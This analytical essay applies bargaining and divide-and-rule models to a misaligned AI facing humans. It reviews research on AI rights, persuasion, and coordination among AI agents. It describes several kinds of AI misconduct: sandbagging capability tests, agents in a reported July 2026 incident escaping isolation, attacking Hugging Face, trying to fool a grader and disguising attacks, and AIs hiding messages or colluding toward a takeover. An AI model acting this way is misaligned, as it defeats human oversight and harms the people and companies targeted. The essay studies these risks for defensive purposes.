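In his model, humans and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of what it could. An AI that doesn't care about humans will therefore give up at most a share 1 − θ to keep them working.

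Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a third of them to be as well off as before AI. If the AI can produce 40% of its potential output alone, it will give up to 60% of the resources to humans, which leaves room for a deal that benefits both sides. If it can produce 80% alone, it will give up at most 20%, and humans end up worse off than before AI.

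Humans have leverage from the damage they could do if bargaining failed, as well as from the AI's dependence on them. If they could destroy a fifth of the AI's potential output, an AI that is 80% independent would give up as much as 40% of that output to reach a deal. But if its potential output grew tenfold, the same damage would be only 2% of the total, and the AI would give up at most 22%.

Humans may get much less than the AI would be willing to give, because bargaining guarantees each side only its *disagreement payoff*, what it gets if there is no deal. That can be less than humans had before AI, since the AI may outbid them for land, energy and materials. If humans would lose half of their former welfare without a deal, an AI with almost all the bargaining power could leave them with only half of it, even if it depended heavily on them. As in Segal's contracts with externalities, people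 accept a bad deal because refusing would leave them worse off.

### Two suppliers and one buyer

Mohseni then drops the assumption that humans bargain as one. Suppose two identical countries, Norland and Sudland, can each make the chips an AI needs, and the AI needs only one supplier. Before AI, each country had 10 a year, and it will have 4 if it makes no deal. The chips are worth 100 to the AI.

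If Norland were the only supplier, it could demand far more than 10. But if it asks for 12, Sudland can ask for 11 and get the contract, leaving Norland with 4. Norland would rather ask for 10, Sudland would then ask for 9, and so on. Neither will ask for less than 4, because it can have that without selling anything. At any higher price, the country without the contract gains by asking for slightly less, so both countries end up with 4.

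The result doesn't depend on how much the chips are worth to the AI. Even if they were worth 1,000, the countries would still get 4 each. If Sudland could have 6 without a deal, Norland could get almost 6, which is less than the 10 it had before AI. Competition between the countries is enough, so the AI doesn't need pivotal bribes, threats or different offers for different countries.

The countries could recover their leverage by selling jointly and sharing the income. But each would then be tempted to undercut the other, as in a prisoners' dilemma. In Mohseni's model, suppliers name their prices only once, so his result does not show whether patient suppliers who deal with the AI every year could keep such an agreement.

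Competition among AIs helps humans, as a rival buyer sometimes helped voters. If several AIs bid to work with a united humanity, the winner gives humans the full 1 − θ, which is 60% of the resources when the AIs are 40% independent, 20% when they are 80% independent, and nothing when they no longer need humans. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

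Competition can also favour AIs that care less about people. Suppose some AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans, others leave nothing, and those that keep more spread faster. The selfish AIs then displace the others unless monitors confiscate at least 20% of their resources on average. If monitors catch only half of the selfish AIs, they must confiscate at least 40% from each one they catch. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as the selfish ones spread.

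### Stopping the AI while humans still can

Suppose humans and an AI each get 5 a year, and humans can stop the AI from becoming more powerful. If they let it continue, there will be 100 a year to share, but the AI will need to give humans only 2. So humans stop it, although both sides would be better off if humans got 10 and the AI got 90. The AI faces the same problem as the government that asked rebels to hand in their weapons.

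A binding promise would solve this. But it would have to bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, so Mohseni advises making such arrangements while humans still have leverage. An AI that cares somewhat about humans can make the problem worse. In one of his numerical examples, humans wastefully stop the AI in 65% of scenarios if it is indifferent to them, and in 86% if it puts a weight of 0.8 out of 1 on their welfare. The second AI gives them a better deal today, so they have more to lose by letting it continue.

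Humans must also know how capable the AI is. If humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by deliberately doing badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. This holds if the AI loses little by hiding its capability and highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to let low scorers continue. Mohseni concludes that a decision to stop an AI shouldn't depend only on its measured capability.

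### Who gains from controlling the chips

Some proposals for governing AI rely on control of computing, such as chips and data centres. Mohseni's result about identical suppliers implies that this gives leverage only to those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one computed example, an elite of 5% of the population controls such an input. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is about 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about humans. Everyone else needs the AI to put a weight of 0.81 on human welfare to stay better off, even when it is only 50% independent.

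That gap arises because the example also assumes that the rest of the population bargains less effectively and would lose more if bargaining failed. If the rest of the population had the elite's figures, they would need no goodwill from the AI at 50% independence. The example therefore shows only how control of computing could leave most people behind.

Mohseni also assumes that AI will become more independent and relatively less vulnerable to humans, and will bargain more effectively. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the AI may continue to depend on humans. He accepts that humans could keep what they had if the AI could reach its goals without taking it, but replies that an AI with an open-ended goal can use any resources it gets. He also considers the objection that laws could protect people, but answers that somebody must enforce them after humans have lost their leverage. If the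 enforcer is another AI, that AI would have to care about humans.

### Would legal rights for AIs keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start from a game in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both attack.

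A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Courts could enforce small contracts, though, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such trade gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

This sum values distant trades as much as immediate ones. With a discount factor of δ between trades, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A discount factor that high is plausible if trades are minutes apart, but not if they are months apart.

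Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation can become the dominant strategy, but in their final table attacking is still the best response to an attack, so the contracts have turned the prisoners' dilemma into a stag hunt. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side prefers trading only if it is more than 50% sure that the other won't attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the side needs to be only about 17% sure.

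They are more doubtful about a right not to be switched off or deleted. An AI will obey rather than attack only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans will make it work for them rather than leave it alone only if they get more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw such a right, because it costs them money.

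Other authors disagree about how far AI rights should go. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes letting AIs own the computing resources they run on, and argues that they would stay loyal partly because the law would protect them from one another. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. It proposes balancing AIs' rights against human rights, much as the law already resolves conflicts between human rights. The worry also matters in Mohseni's model, because the ability to switch an AI off is leverage.

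Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, because weaker systems are easy to control and much stronger ones may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. Salib and Goldstein also treat humanity as one player, as models of war do with each country. Contract rights would let an AI make separate deals with anyone willing, but a model with only one human player can't show whether the AI could use those deals to divide people.

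### Models with a single human side

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to humans and AIs. The two sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose they are competing for a prize worth 100 and war would cost each side 20. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of the prize gives both at least that much. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A deal may also fail because the AI will soon be stronger, as in Mohseni's model, or because the two sides lack shared focal points. For example, an AI may have no cities or civilians, so an agreement to spare them would bind only the AI.

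Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and possibly territory or citizenship for AIs. He discusses how AIs might organize themselves well enough to fight, but his model leaves out conflicts of interest within human states.

Two other papers describe a stag hunt between one human player and one AI. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), human authorities decide whether to trust the AI or act against it first. Peace is an equilibrium only if the AI expects to gain more from cooperating than from seizing power. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that humans could no longer enforce a peaceful equilibrium once AI surpassed their abilities.

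*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) instead models one person with several AI advisers, whose designers have different aims. Suppose a patient has one adviser that favours surgery too much and another that favours it too little, but an average of their aims matches her own. The paper proves that, under conditions like these, she does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. She benefits because the designers compete, and they might stop competing if they could agree on what to tell her.

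## Which assumptions of the models would a misaligned AI meet?

The ruler in the classic models already controls the state, so the kleptocrat can bribe one group by waiving its taxes and giving it what he takes from the other. A misaligned AI would start with no taxes to waive, no police to collect them and no legal standing to sign a contract, and its developer could retrain it or shut it down. But it could work much faster than any ruler and run many copies of itself at once.

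The table lists ten assumptions behind the models and shows whether the AI systems of 2026 seem to meet them. Most of the evidence comes from studies done for other purposes, so several judgments are tentative.

| Assumption | Where it matters most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler has resources to bribe or punish with | kleptocracy, vote buying | Not met at the start |
| It can make each target a different offer | kleptocracy, exclusive contracts | Probably met, in text |
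| It sees what each target did | pivotal bribes, punishing the disloyal | Unknown |
| It can reply before a challenge is complete | kleptocracy | Met for slow, open challenges only |
| Targets believe its promises and threats | almost everywhere | Not met by law, partly by habit |
| It acts as one player | everywhere | Unknown |
| No rival buyer bids against it | vote buying | Not met |
| Targets can't talk or make contracts | pivotal bribes, stag hunts | Not met within countries |
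| It needs some humans to go along with it | everywhere | Met today |
| Targets know whom they face | threats, reputation | Unknown |

### Money and force

Suppose a group expects to lose 1 a year for as long as a misaligned AI keeps running. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth 10 today, so the AI would have to offer the group 10 for its consent. A kleptocrat would take the 10 from the other group, but the AI would have to earn it, steal it or persuade somebody to hand it over.

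A misaligned AI might raise some money by persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with either an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. But the sums were small and the charity was famous, and about four and a half months later neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

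An AI may find it easier to acquire the means to punish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent got a key that could reboot or delete some of the company's running servers, but held back on ethical grounds. A less scrupulous agent could use such a key to threaten a company, but not a farmer.

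An AI without money or force can't make the kleptocrat's counter-offer or punish people selectively. It could still try to change what people expect of one another, which is enough for a ruler to break a coalition in a stag hunt.

### Talking to everyone separately

The kleptocrat with no outside income could collect nothing if the law made him treat both groups alike. An AI could easily treat its targets differently by talking to each one privately, and it's likely to be good at persuading them. In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them by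 4.6 points more than the debaters.

This advantage came from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A long list of claims might work because it is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. That would be a crude kind of tailoring, but the experiments can't show whether this is why. The experiments also offered nobody any terms, so they don't test the different bribes that the models require.

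In the tax game, an AI that lowered one group's confidence in the other from 70% to 60% could break up a joint refusal without a bribe. It is unclear whether an AI could do this, because the experiments measured opinions about policies, not trust in other people. The participants had also volunteered to talk to strangers, whereas in practice an AI would have to get past account checks and hold people's attention.

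The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. This decline wouldn't matter to a ruler who needs to influence one vote. But the farmers' ruler stays in power because his supporters keep fearing the miners year after year, and an AI that relied on such a fear would have to keep renewing it.

The evidence on AI bargaining is less impressive. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had students and faculty play a conquest game similar to the board game Risk against three AI opponents. Each player had a secret goal and could make private deals that nobody enforced. The humans won 41.5% of their games. In AI-only games from the same starting positions, the average agent won 22.0% and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%, which was not significantly different from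 the humans' rate.

The AI agents also gave more away than the humans did. They promised to send an opponent troops about six times as often per deal, and they were quicker to accept a first offer. Some of this was habit that instructions could change. In a larger set of games, the average agent's win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9% when O'Neill and colleagues told it to bargain more aggressively.

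### Seeing a challenge and answering it

Dal Bó's developer has to see how each neighbour voted, and the leader in the laboratory game has to see who challenged him. Whether a misaligned AI would meet this assumption depends on which accounts and records it could read.

The July incident suggests that even a large group of agents can badly misjudge its situation. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through one particular bug and retrieve a secret string. The test designers estimated that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Within hours, the agents had found a way to compute the string without using the bug, but they assumed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained this way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using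 such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the string.

The kleptocrat also needs time to make his counter-offer. An AI that answers in under a second could easily make one in time if its opponents debated for weeks in public or in emails it could read.

But humans can shut down an AI without announcing it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside ended their runs unexpectedly. The next day Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active. One of them took the resulting error message to mean that the server was overloaded, and decided to wait until it recovered.

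An AI that can't respond in time to an attempt to remove it is like a kleptocrat who can't change the taxes he has announced. It can stay in place only by treating people well enough beforehand that they don't want to remove it. But a shutdown can be incomplete. A later group of agents found the message board that the first group had used, and adopted some of that group's methods.

### Would anyone believe its promises?

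Rulers struggle to make believable promises, and an AI would have two additional problems. No court would enforce its contracts, unless the law gave it the kind of rights Salib and Goldstein propose. Its developer could also retrain it, so even an AI that meant to keep a promise couldn't guarantee that its later versions would keep it.

AI agents nevertheless keep many promises that nobody enforces. In the conquest game, the average agent kept 70.2% of its agreements, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% and the humans kept 65.4%. *Cooperate to Compete* describes humans in its abstract as significantly less reliable than the agents, but its results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bribing with promises that are kept 70% of the time is more expensive than bribing with cash, but still possible. A target that would accept 10 in cash should want a promise of about 14.

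Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the average agent sent a deceptive message in 20% of its negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%. When the researchers instructed the agents to deceive, the average agent's win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. These figures are a poor guide to what a misaligned AI would do with much more at stake. An AI that can't make believable promises can still pay in advance, but only if it has the money.

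The kleptocrat's threat also works only if his opponents know he could make the counter-offer, which they never see. An AI that hides behind false names can mislead people, but it can't use its power to deter them or build a reputation for keeping its word. The agents in the July incident had a similar problem with each other, because anyone could post on their message board under any name. After some cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 of them began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. An AI could do the same with people, but it would then have to reveal that its messages came from a single source.

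Concealment helps the attacker in other models. In the model by Che, Huang and Lim, a bystander stays out of the fight because she misjudges what the attacker wants. Some agents in the July incident disguised attacks on Hugging Face as routine diagnostics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so telling people they are dealing with an AI may not protect them much.

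### Do many copies act as one?

In the models, the ruler is one decision-maker, but a misaligned AI might be thousands of copies running at once. If the copies had different interests, or left the risky work to one another, humans could divide them as a ruler divides his targets.

Copies of the same model are good at making the same choice but worse than people at making different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city, without letting them communicate. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When different answers earned the reward, copies agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Dividing an opposition means treating targets differently, and copies that couldn't communicate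 might fail to do this because they all make the same offer to the same group.

Communication can solve this problem, and in July the agents worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages through a software cache. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, partly because it saw "too many duplicate efforts". In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

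Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest. Many of these volunteers thought they would fail anyway. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. It loses 0.05 expected passes and the others gain 2 in total, so it will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a fortieth of its own. Tullock's citizen has much more to lose and almost no influence on the result, so he stays at home.

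The agents' cooperation was far from perfect. Some ignored requests to hold off, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. Another proposed an experiment to help the group but called off its own attempt because it might fail its task. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

More importantly, the agents had almost nothing to compete for, because one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Members of a committee dividing 99 units, by contrast, can gain only at each other's expense. The incident shows that agents can coordinate when they want the same thing, but not how they would divide power or resources. About 95% of the agents were also copies of a single model, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they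 warn that these readers may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

Agents may also follow one another without a plan. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes an experiment by the security company Check Point where an agent could finish a report only by opening a forbidden folder. The agent could read messages from ten teammates scripted by the researchers. It broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind about the rule, and in 98% when eight did. Teammates who argued openly for breaking the rule made the agent less likely to break it. This looks like Granovetter's crowd, so a few agents might determine what a large group does.

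### Would several misaligned AIs stay together?

A rival buyer often makes targets more expensive, and an AI would have many rivals. The persuasion experiments used models from four companies, so people could ask one AI for help if another was trying to mislead them. But a second AI would not protect them if it was working toward the same outcome, and misaligned AIs with different goals could still agree to take power from humans and divide the gains.

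One reason to expect AIs to ally with each other is that they may negotiate much faster among themselves than with people. They could exchange thousands of proposals while a government was drafting one, and they might hide their messages in ordinary text. They might also inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals. Humans who couldn't check an AI's goals would be left out of such an agreement. If two AIs accused each other, these humans also couldn't easily tell which one was telling the truth.

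One reason to try splitting misaligned AIs is that humans need only one informer. Suppose two AIs plan a takeover that has a 60% chance of success and would bring each of them 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Taking part is then worth 30 to each, so humans can win one over with a reliable offer of slightly more than 30. If that AI thinks there is only an even chance that its partner would share the gains afterwards, taking part is worth 15 to it, and an offer of slightly more than 15 is enough.

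Humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, while the AIs would have to rely on partners that were already deceiving their developers. Rulers and their allies often turn on each other because they can't rely on each other's promises, as in Roessler's account of purges. An AI might also value each additional unit less than the last. If 50 units are only about 1.7 times as valuable to it as 18, a certain 18 is worth about as much as a 60% chance of 50. Some AIs might be only slightly misaligned and prefer the humans' side.

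However, humans might fail to make a good enough offer. They may be unwilling to give up anything or too divided to agree on the terms. An AI that thinks humans will keep their promise only half the time would want more than 60 in the example. The argument is also weaker if an AI wants as many resources as it can get, because no modest reward will satisfy it.

Adding more AIs makes an informer more likely only if they decide independently. If each of ten AIs independently has a 90% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance stays at 90%. The results of Ballestero and colleagues suggest that copies of one model would be closer to always deciding alike than to deciding independently. Pairs of different models also matched more often than people did when matching was rewarded, but by a smaller margin than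 copies did.

In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting humans, the chance that none would do so would have been less than one in 100,000. But nobody had offered them a reward, and some didn't see an easy way to report anything. The incident suggests that humans shouldn't count on agents to inform unprompted, but it is weak evidence of what a good reward and a clear way to report would achieve.

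### Can the targets still talk and sign contracts?

If Dal Bó's neighbours can fine one another for voting yes, the developer has to compensate each of them in full. People within a country can already make such agreements through contracts, parties and unions, and an AI would have no power to forbid them. Countries have no court to enforce agreements between them, so the model of two countries that undercut each other to supply an AI with chips comes closer to meeting the assumption that the parties can't make binding agreements.

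People can also talk to each other, which helped the responders in the laboratory a great deal. But those responders knew they were writing to each other. AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, and hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, so an AI could join the conversation the targets need to have in private.

People might not notice if a misaligned AI misled them. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had lied. A miner who reads that the farmers have made a separate deal might not be able to tell whether it is true. Groups whose members know each other and can meet in person, such as many unions, would be harder to fool than groups whose members know each other only online.

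### Does the AI need anyone's consent?

Divide and rule helps a ruler only if a united opposition could stop him and a divided one could not. In July, OpenAI could end its agents' runs, and Hugging Face could revoke their access to its systems. Either company could act without the other's agreement, so there was no coalition to break.

Suppose five bodies, such as a developer, a cloud company and three governments, would each lose 100 if a misaligned AI kept running. As in Dal Bó's model, the AI offers each of them a penny for not acting, plus another 100 if that body's restraint is decisive. If any one of them could shut the AI down alone and all five hold back, each body's restraint is decisive, and the AI owes 500 plus five pennies. If it takes at least three to shut the AI down and they all still hold back, nobody's restraint is decisive, and the AI owes five pennies.

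A misaligned AI is in the weakest position when several bodies can each shut it down without anyone's permission. But any of them could then also switch off a useful AI by mistake, or demand payment for leaving it on.

If copies of the AI run in places that no single body controls, humans would have to act together to stop it, and each might wait for the others, as in the classic models. If the AI later needs neither human workers nor human permission, it has no reason to bribe or divide anyone. The divide-and-rule models therefore apply to the period in between, when no single body could stop the AI any longer but humans together still could.
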